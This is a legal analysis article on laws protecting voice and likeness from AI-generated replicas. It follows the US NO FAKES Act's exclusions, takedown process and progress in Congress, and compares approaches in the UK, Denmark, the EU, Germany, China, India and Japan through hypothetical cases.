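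A film-maker can check a project against a list like this before shooting, which is harder under a general test such as California's "transformative use". The list still leaves room for argument, because satire and commentary must be "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", and the bill defines neither phrase. A biographical film loses its exclusion if the replica gives the false impression that the work is an authentic recording in which the person took part. The exclusion also does not cover a replica's singing on a film's soundtrack, except where the First Amendment protects it. None of the exclusions covers sexually explicit replicas.

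Nonprofit libraries and archives are exempt, as are accredited nonprofit schools and universities when they have no commercial purpose. The committee also responded to the games industry. An article on Mondaq had warned that developers who let players design lifelike characters could be liable if a character happened to resemble someone. The committee's text excludes characters that players generate or customise in a game from "user uploaded material", which should spare many games the removal duties, but it does not exempt replicas that developers themselves put in a game.

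### State law

The act would override state-law claims over digital replicas in expressive works such as films and songs, but not claims that existed on 2 January 2025, so Tennessee's ELVIS Act would survive (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). State laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas would survive whatever their date.

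The cut-off date would keep the rights people already had and prevent a new round of differing state laws. Companies would still have to follow both the federal act and the older state laws, so there would be no single national rule. Overriding every state law would be simpler for companies, but would take rights away from performers in states with strong protection.

The act's cutoff date for state laws may cause disputes in New York. The state's legislators removed the disclaimer defence for replicas of dead performers in December 2025, eleven months after the cutoff, so a producer could argue that the federal act overrides the stricter state law. This would usually gain the producer little, since the federal act doesn't accept a disclaimer as a defence either.

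### One satirical video, from notice to court

Suppose a comedian called Priya posts a video labelled "AI parody" on a large video site. In it, a realistic replica of the action star Conrad Vale advertises soup and apologises for all his previous product endorsements.

On day 1, Vale's agent sends the site a notice identifying Vale and the video. In it, the agent states a good-faith belief that Vale did not authorise the replica and that no exclusion applies. He must also sign the notice, physically or electronically, and declare under penalty of perjury that he has authority to act for Vale.

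The site removes the video on day 2, before any judge has seen it. The bill sets no deadline in hours and requires removal "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". The site could leave the video up if it thought Priya's satire defence was good, but it would owe at least $25,000 if a court later disagreed. The bill limits what a site owes to Vale's actual losses if the site reasonably believed the video was not a replica at all, but not if it reasonably believed the replica was satire.

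To contest the removal, Priya has to send a counter-notice that she has signed by hand, in person, in front of a notary. She must give her address and telephone number, explain briefly why the video is satire, state under penalty of perjury that she believes the removal was a mistake, and agree to the jurisdiction of a federal court. If the site decides to restore the video, it must try to send a copy of the counter-notice to whoever complained. An anonymous satirist would have to reveal her name to the person she made fun of.

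The site receives the counter-notice on day 5. Under the bill's text, a site that receives a valid counter-notice can leave the video down for good and keep its protection from liability. This matches Manatt's description of the duty as applying to a site that "opts to replace" the video, but not Donaldson's account, in which the site restores the video if nobody sues within 14 days. A site that chooses to restore the video must wait at least 14 days, until day 19, but has no deadline for doing so.

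Neither copyright law nor the NO FAKES Act would require websites to restore material they have removed. But copyright law gives them an incentive that the bill lacks, because it protects them from an uploader's claims over a removal only if they follow its restoration procedure.

Once Vale files a lawsuit, even before any ruling, the site must keep the video down, or take it down again if it has already gone back up. If he wins, Priya owes at least $5,000 plus his lawyers' fees. If she wins, he pays her lawyers only if he sued in bad faith, so she could win and still owe her own lawyer far more than $5,000.

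Either side can be penalized for knowingly making a false statement. The penalty is $25,000 or the other side's losses and legal costs, whichever is greater. Failing to consider the exclusions in good faith counts as a knowing falsehood, so if Vale's agent sent the notice without watching the video, Priya could claim the $25,000 from him. An honest mistake carries no penalty, but Priya may not be sure a court would believe her, and $25,000 is five times the minimum she would owe for the video itself.

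### Who supports the bill

SAG-AFTRA, the major record companies, the Motion Picture Association, Disney, YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI endorse the 2026 bill, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Sen. Blackburn's office. SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, called the bill "a powerful and necessary step". Sen. Coons said that nobody should have to worry about someone stealing their voice or likeness, "whether they're Tom Hanks or an 8th grader in Wilmington".

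Record companies have reason to support the act because it would let them sue over replicas of artists they have under exclusive contract. The RIAA, their trade association, says in *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes* that the act would also reduce litigation, because platforms that remove replicas promptly would avoid liability.

The same protection attracts YouTube and TikTok to the bill, while OpenAI would gain the exemption for general-purpose generators. Music streaming services are more cautious. Spotify said there was "still work to do", and its trade association said some issues remained unresolved. The National Music Publishers' Association supports the bill but also wants protection against unlicensed AI training, which the bill does not cover.

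### Objections and the sponsors' answers

FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, objected that an earlier version turned a narrow protection into "a broad property right". It argued that the law can already punish fraud and defamation, whether or not someone uses AI. One of the sponsors' own examples supports this argument, since the authorities arrested and charged a Baltimore school athletic director under existing law after he used AI to fake a recording of the principal making racist remarks. But a narrator who loses a job reading a cookery book to a clone of her own voice may have no fraud or defamation claim.

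FIRE is right that the act creates a broad right. *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound*, a supporting article in the Daily Journal, says the act regulates copying "for commercial exploitation or performance replacement", but the liability rule requires neither. A fan who posts a free, affectionate video of an actor reciting a poem would need permission unless the video fits an exclusion. Congress could limit the act to those two uses, and a narrator replaced by a replica of their own voice would still have a claim.

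The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the exclusions are a closed list. The sponsors answer that the list follows recognised First Amendment protections. Cato is right that the list is closed. The bill's text has no catch-all, although Donaldson's summary describes the list as covering news, parody, criticism "and similar forms of speech". A defendant could still rely on the First Amendment, since Congress cannot remove a constitutional defence, and the counter-notice rules allow for other valid legal defences. These defences are much more useful to a film studio with lawyers than to a fan.

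Cato also warns that platforms will remove even speech the bill allows. The sponsors responded to such concerns by adding the counter-notice procedure and penalties for false notices. These improve on earlier versions, which gave uploaders no formal way to contest a removal. But the critics have the stronger argument on this point, because a site loses nothing by ignoring a valid counter-notice. Changing "opts to replace" to a duty to restore would answer much of the objection. Congress could go further and require sites to leave disputed satire online until a court rules, but fraudulent advertisements posing as satire would then stay up too.

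Critics also object that a label is no defence under the bill. They question what harm Priya has done if her viewers know that the soup advertisement is fake. The bill doesn't accept this argument because the right protects a person's choice over how their likeness is used, as well as protecting the audience from deception. That makes sense when a drama replaces an actor with a labelled copy, since the label doesn't give the actor the job back, but it makes less sense for a video that competes with nobody's work. A clear label could still help defend a biographical film by showing that viewers would not mistake it for an authentic recording.

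The licensing rules worry people who otherwise want strong protection. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge and the Electronic Frontier Foundation have warned about "click-wrap" licences, which people accept by ticking a box in an app's terms. The sponsors can respond that the bill limits licences to 10 years and requires them to describe the uses. But American law generally accepts electronic signatures, and the bill doesn't require a stricter form of signature for a licence, although it would require a user to find a notary to get a removed video restored. A young actor could therefore license his face for 10 years with a click, provided the terms described the uses.

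A ten-year licence is a long commitment for a performer with little bargaining power. An actor who signs an exclusive one at 22 may be unable to license his replica to anyone else until he is 32, by which time he may be famous. A company could also make renewal a condition of his next job. Under the bill, unlike the California and New York contract statutes, it makes no difference whether a lawyer or union represented him. Those statutes would probably still help him, because the act would override only state claims over replicas, not state rules on whether a contract is enforceable. A shorter limit for people who sign without a lawyer would protect him better without affecting stars.

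The bill would create no liability for conduct covered by a licence or contract signed before the act becomes law. For example, a presenter who signed away "all digital uses" of her voice in 2019 could not use the act against the company that holds that contract.

### Progress in Congress

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on 18 June 2026. According to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns about the bill, and Democrat Alex Padilla was concerned about the duties it would place on platforms.

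By then the bill had become part of a larger negotiation. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration offered to back the bill, along with children's online safety and age-verification laws, if Congress would block state AI laws. The talks did not produce a deal.

On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but fails if one senator objects. Cruz objected and, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), asked whether the act could cover the AI images that Trump shares or satire from The Onion. Blackburn replied that the bill was aimed at scams and would not threaten free speech. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz had voted for the bill in committee and said he was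 happy to work with Blackburn on it.

The bill's text protects Cruz's examples fairly well. Many of the images politicians share are too obviously artificial to count as "highly realistic", and The Onion would have a strong claim to the satire exclusion. But protection for a realistic fake of a political opponent would depend on what a judge considered "bona fide" and in the public interest, and a website might remove the fake long before a judge saw it.

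Despite Cruz's objection, the Senate's leaders could still schedule an ordinary debate and vote, but they would normally need 60 of the 100 senators to end the debate, and it would take up days of the Senate's time. Congress could also attach the bill to a larger bill that it has to pass, such as a spending bill. Either way, the House would have to agree, and its Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill by late June.

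This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. If the NO FAKES Act expires, its sponsors would have to introduce a fifth version, and the committee's unanimous vote would not carry over. Thom Tillis and Dick Durbin, two of the bill's sponsors, did not seek re-election in 2026. Cruz's term runs until 2031.

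## Likeness protection in the United Kingdom, Europe and Asia

Suppose a mattress company clones the voice of a famous British actor, Edmund Hale, for an online advertisement. A comedy group then uses another clone in a sketch where Hale reads out his worst reviews and demands an apology from each critic. Hale agreed to neither use. Whether he can stop them, and what he can recover, varies a great deal from country to country.

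### United Kingdom

British law gives people no general right over their own voice or appearance, so Hale has to rely on a law made for another purpose. For the advertisement, his best claim is passing off, which lets someone sue a business for misleading buyers about who supplies or has approved a product. He must show that he has a reputation with commercial value, that the advertisement misled people into thinking he endorsed the mattress, and that this harmed him.

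The racing driver Eddie Irvine won on this basis in 2002, after a radio station altered a photograph of him on the phone so that he seemed to be listening to its broadcasts. The Court of Appeal later raised his damages from £2,000 to £25,000, the least he would have charged for a real endorsement. Rihanna also won against Topshop, which had sold a T-shirt with her picture, but only because buyers were likely to think she had approved it. The judges said that celebrities have no general right to control the use of their image.

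Protection for voices is less certain. In 1959 the actor Alastair Sim tried to stop Heinz from broadcasting a commercial in which another actor imitated his voice. The courts refused him an urgent order without settling whether imitating a voice could be passing off. Hale would have a reasonable chance today, since Irvine's case established that a false endorsement can amount to passing off. But he would probably lose if the advertisement opened with a statement that the voice was AI-generated and that he had no connection with the advertiser. An unknown narrator would struggle even without a disclaimer, because listeners who have never heard of her can't think she is endorsing anything.

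Data protection law applies whether or not a person is famous. A recording that people can link to a living person is personal data, so the mattress company needs a lawful reason to use Hale's voice. He can ask it to stop and to delete the clone, and can claim compensation, including for distress. However, consent is only one of several lawful reasons, the law does not protect the dead, and the comedy group could try to use the exemption for artistic work. Enforcement is another weakness, and Equity's petition for new rights, Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, describes it as "completely lacking" for both data protection and copyright law.

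Performers' rights under British copyright law let Hale control recordings of his performances and copies of those recordings. A clone that speaks new words does not copy a recording. The company may have copied his old recordings to make the clone, but he would have to show that it did so in Britain and that he had not already signed that right over to a producer.

The sketch is probably safe from all three claims. Nobody would think Hale had endorsed it, and performers' rights have an exception for parody.

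### The letter of 30 November 2026

Equity organised an open letter asking the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, for a new law. Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Olivia Colman and Cate Blanchett signed it. The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) reports that 5,000 Equity members signed, while Bryant's *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (2026) reports that more than 6,000 people did. The signatories want everyone, including politicians and members of the public, to have rights over their "voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness".

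In the UK, the law of passing off protects stars against fake endorsements, and sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been a crime in England and Wales since January 2024. The signatories of a letter reported in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) therefore exaggerated when they wrote, "Currently, there are no protections in place." Their statement is closer to the truth for a little-known narrator who loses work to a clone of her voice. Equity's new deal with Pact would not help her either if the company that cloned her had not signed it.

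The signatories asked for a right to prevent "malicious" replicas, but the word fits their purpose poorly. It might not cover the mattress company, which bears Hale no malice, yet a politician could easily apply it to a satirical sketch. A law requiring consent for commercial uses, with a separate exception for satire, would suit performers better.

The government has not promised such a law. It asked for views on personality rights in a consultation on copyright and AI that opened in December 2024. More recently, Nandy pledged to "tackle abusive and non-consensual images", and Equity (2026) responded by urging her to back personality rights. Her pledge could lead to stronger rules on sexual deepfakes without addressing cloned voices in advertisements.

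### Denmark

Denmark has gone further than Britain, but its law is not yet in force. The government and several other parties agreed on the plan in June 2025 and intended it to take effect on 1 July 2026, but the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, did not introduce the bill until 8 October 2026. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that she hopes it can take effect at the New Year.

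The bill would require consent before anyone shares a realistic digital imitation of a person. The October bill may differ in detail from the culture ministry's earlier *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which sets out two rights:

- A general right for everyone, famous or not, over realistic imitations of their physical characteristics, such as their face, voice or way of moving.
- A right for performers over realistic imitations of their performances.

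Both last until 50 years after the year of the person's death. They cover only sharing with the public, so someone could still play a clone of Hale at a private party.

The general right also protects foreigners, so Hale could use it against the advertisement. The company would have to prove that he had consented. He could not use the performers' right, which covers only nationals and residents of the European Economic Area. According to the law firm Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a court could order the removal of an infringing copy and the victim could seek damages, but there would be no criminal penalty.

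The general right is weaker against advertising because it covers only imitations that people are likely to confuse with the real person. According to the ministry's notes, a clear label makes confusion less likely. If the company announces that the voice is AI-generated, the right may not apply at all. Hale would then have to rely on older Danish rules. The country's Supreme Court held in 1965 that a business may not use someone's picture commercially without consent, and radio and television advertisements may not refer to a person without permission. An online advertisement that uses only a voice does not clearly fall under either rule.

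The sketch would normally be lawful because the bill exempts satire, parody and social criticism. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the exemption does not cover misinformation that seriously endangers others. Hale's angry reading of his reviews is unlikely to do that, but a realistic "confession" to a crime might, even if its makers called it a joke. Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. Someone turned a photograph from her own profile into a video of her appearing to speak.

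The Danish authorities say they do not intend to give citizens a new copyright, although news reports often describe their plan as giving people copyright in their own faces. Karttunen (2026), in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that this description is misleading because copyright protects original creative work, and nobody creates their own face in that sense. The authorities chose the copyright act partly because it already regulates much of the material that people use to make imitations.

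Bernt Hugenholtz, a professor of copyright law, thinks Denmark chose the wrong legal framework. The parliament's culture committee put his criticism to the minister in a question published by Folketinget (2025). Copyright traditionally helps people share and exploit work through licences and payment, while the Danish plan aims to stop sharing. The objection is fair in theory, but an actor trying to get a fake advertisement removed will care more about whether the right works. EU law requires anyone who reports a video to a platform to explain why it is illegal, and a specific rule makes that easier. The sceptics Karttunen describes have a better practical objection, that victims already have several laws to use and would gain more from stronger enforcement.

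### The European Union's duty to label deepfakes

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act addresses deception by requiring companies that make AI generators to put machine-readable marks on their output. Those who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, a duty that has applied since 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give the makers of generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks.

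Makers of evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works must still disclose a deepfake, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The comedy group could probably put a notice in the opening titles instead of leaving a banner across Hale's face for the whole sketch. This article doesn't require someone who makes a deepfake purely as a hobby to label it.

A voice can be labelled as synthetic even if the person it imitates never agreed to its use and was not paid. The mattress company could comply fully with Article 50 by announcing that its voice is AI-generated, and Hale would still have lost a fee and become the company's voice. If the company left out the label, regulators could fine it, but Hale would not receive the money.

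In Denmark, the AI Act could weaken the imitated person's protection, because the label it requires the company to add may take the advertisement outside the general Danish right. Parliament could avoid this by providing that a label is no defence when someone uses an imitation to sell a product. The French criminal offence has the same weakness. According to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), it covers unauthorised AI content only where the content's artificial nature is neither obvious nor disclosed.

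### Germany: the German voice of Bruce Willis

Manfred Lehmann has dubbed Bruce Willis into German for decades. A YouTuber with an online shop used an AI voice that sounded like Lehmann in two videos, which mixed political satire with promotion of the shop. Lehmann sued, and a regional court in Berlin ruled in his favour in August 2025.

The court relied on the general right of personality, which includes a right to one's own voice. German judges developed this general right from the constitution's protection of human dignity and personal freedom. The YouTuber said he had obtained the voice from a software provider, but the court did not think it mattered whether software or a human impersonator had produced the imitation. Viewers could recognise Lehmann, and some would think he had agreed to take part.

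The court ordered the YouTuber to pay €4,000, or €2,000 a video, as the licence fee Lehmann could have charged, plus legal costs. The sum is modest, but Lehmann did not have to prove that he had lost any particular job.

The case combines the two halves of Hale's problem. The YouTuber argued that his videos were satire, but he was not satirising Lehmann. He used a familiar voice to make his material more attractive and bring customers to his shop. On that reasoning, Hale would win against the mattress company. The comedy group has a much better defence than the YouTuber did, because its sketch makes fun of how Hale takes criticism.

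### China: owning the recording is not owning the voice

A voice artist surnamed Yin recorded audiobooks for a media company in Beijing. The media company owned the copyright in the recordings and gave them to a software company, which used them to build a text-to-speech voice. Other businesses resold the voice, and Yin discovered it in a popular dubbing app.

In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided the case under China's Civil Code, which extends the protection of a person's portrait to their voice. The judges held that the law protects an AI voice if listeners can link it to a particular person by its tone, intonation and speaking style. The media company's copyright in the recordings did not give it the right to authorise an AI copy of Yin's voice.

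The media company and the software company had to pay her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. The software company and the app's operator also had to apologise. The businesses that had bought the finished voice in good faith did not have to pay damages.

This ruling would help many performers whose old contracts gave a producer all rights in a recording. It would also help Hale if the mattress company said it had licensed his films from a studio. The outcome for the sketch is harder to predict because the code allows people to use a portrait without consent for purposes such as news reporting and the public interest, but has no specific exception for parody.

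### India: orders against the whole internet

The Bollywood actor Anil Kapoor complained to the Delhi High Court in September 2023 that people were selling merchandise with his face on it and offering him as a motivational speaker without his knowledge. He also complained that they were using AI to put his face on other bodies and exploiting his catchphrase "jhakaas", which roughly means "fantastic".

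India has no statute on personality rights. The judge, Prathiba Singh, relied on the constitutional right to privacy, passing off and a celebrity's right to earn money from endorsements. She temporarily banned 16 defendants, and others Kapoor had not yet identified, from using his name, voice or likeness for commercial gain, including with AI. She also ordered several web addresses suspended and a list of links blocked.

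Hale could use an order like this against the mattress company and then against the next company that copied the advertisement. The order was quick, but the judge made it before hearing from most of the people it affected. Singh accepted that the law protects genuine criticism, satire and parody. Even so, if Hale's lawyers put the sketch on a list of links to block, it could be blocked before the comedy group could defend it.

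### Japan: a right that courts have not tested on voices

In the leading Japanese case, the pop duo Pink Lady sued after a weekly magazine printed 14 old photographs of them in 2007 beside an article about losing weight by dancing to their songs. Japan's Supreme Court ruled against the singers in 2012.

The court did recognise a right of publicity, based on personality rights, but limited it to uses whose only real purpose is to exploit a celebrity's power to attract customers. The judges gave three examples: selling the image itself, putting it on goods to make them stand out, and using it in advertising. The Pink Lady photographs illustrated an article, so the right did not cover their use.

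The mattress advertisement is close to the third example, but the sketch is not close to any of them. That case, however, was about photographs. Kato notes that no Japanese court has tested whether the right covers a voice, and that no statute deals with unauthorised voice cloning. The gap is conspicuous because Japan has a large voice-acting industry, and 26 professional voice actors started a campaign against unauthorised generative AI there in 2024. By June 2026 the Japanese authorities had begun to examine when people should be liable for AI copies of a voice or likeness, according to IP Helpdesk.

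### Property and dignity

California treats a dead performer's likeness as property that heirs can inherit and sell. Under China's Civil Code, by contrast, people cannot give up their personality rights, transfer them or leave them to their heirs. Most other legal systems fall between the two.

| Country | The mattress advertisement | The sketch | After Hale's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Unlawful if it misleads people about his endorsement | Probably lawful | No general right to inherit |
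| Denmark (proposed) | Needs consent, but a clear label may avoid the general right | Lawful unless it is seriously harmful misinformation | 50 years |
| Germany | Needs consent | Probably lawful, because it is about him | Heirs can claim for commercial use for 10 years |
| China | Needs consent | Uncertain | Close relatives can sue, but do not inherit the right |
| India | A court would probably ban it | Lawful in principle, at risk from blocking orders | The Delhi High Court ruled in 2023 that the right ends |
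| Japan | Probably unlawful, though no court has ruled on voices | Probably lawful | Unsettled |

While Hale is alive and has signed nothing, the choice between a dignity model and a property model makes little difference to how the law treats the advertisement. The Berlin court applied a right based on dignity and still awarded a licence fee, as a property owner would expect. The choice matters much more once he has signed a contract.

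Suppose Hale, at 23 and short of money, had sold an audio company the right to use his voice forever. If that right were ordinary property, the sale would normally bind him and the company could resell it. Under the Chinese code, he could license his voice but not give up the right itself. He could terminate a licence with no clear end date after giving reasonable notice. He could end a fixed-term licence early for a good reason, though he might have to compensate the company. A court would also resolve doubts about the wording in his favour.

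The Danish draft uses both models. Performers' rights over imitations of their performances follow the copyright rules on transfer, inheritance and debts, and an organisation can license these rights collectively. The ministry ruled out collective licensing for the general right because a face or voice is too closely tied to the person. People can withdraw consent under the general right at any time, but this does not undo earlier publication and may leave them liable for breach of contract.

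The best argument for treating likeness rights as property is that producers will pay more for permission the star can't withdraw just before a film's release. Actors can also leave a valuable right to their children. Property gives someone a financial reason to enforce the right, whereas a grieving family may not want to spend years in court.

The best argument for basing likeness rights on dignity is that performers can't sell such a right outright, so they have a second chance if they sign a bad contract when young. The right also protects people whose voices have no market value, and lets performers object to a humiliating replica even if they lose no work because of it. The apology to Yin fits this view, because money alone would have treated the copying only as a failure to pay.

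Producers reasonably worry about performers withdrawing consent, but a law can let performers refuse new uses while protecting finished films, as the NO FAKES Act would when a licence expires. With that rule in place, dignity is the better starting point for living performers, because they mainly lose the power to make a permanent sale they may regret. Heirs are different, because a right based on the dead person's dignity gives them a weaker claim to decades of income from a replica.

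### Enforcement across borders

Neither model works well once a replica spreads abroad. Karttunen points out that the Danish rules would apply only in Denmark, and large platforms would block illegal content only for users there. Viewers in nearby Malmö could still find the mattress advertisement unless Swedish law also let Hale remove it.

Courts in one EU member state generally enforce money judgments from another without a new trial. Hale would have more difficulty enforcing a judgment outside the EU. The 2019 Hague convention, which the EU and Britain have both joined, makes many civil judgments enforceable abroad, but it excludes disputes over privacy and intellectual property. A claim based on dignity could therefore be excluded as a privacy dispute, and one based on property as an intellectual property dispute.

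The EU's labelling duty has a wider legal reach because it can apply to a foreign company whose AI output people use in the EU, but a European regulator would still have to collect any fine from abroad.

Under Denmark's presidency of the EU Council in late 2025, ministers from every member state except Hungary signed a declaration that citizens need protection against digital replicas made without consent. According to Karttunen, several governments thought the problem went beyond copyright law. If each country protects citizens through a different right, Hale will need a different claim, and probably a different lawyer, in every country where someone can hear the advertisement.
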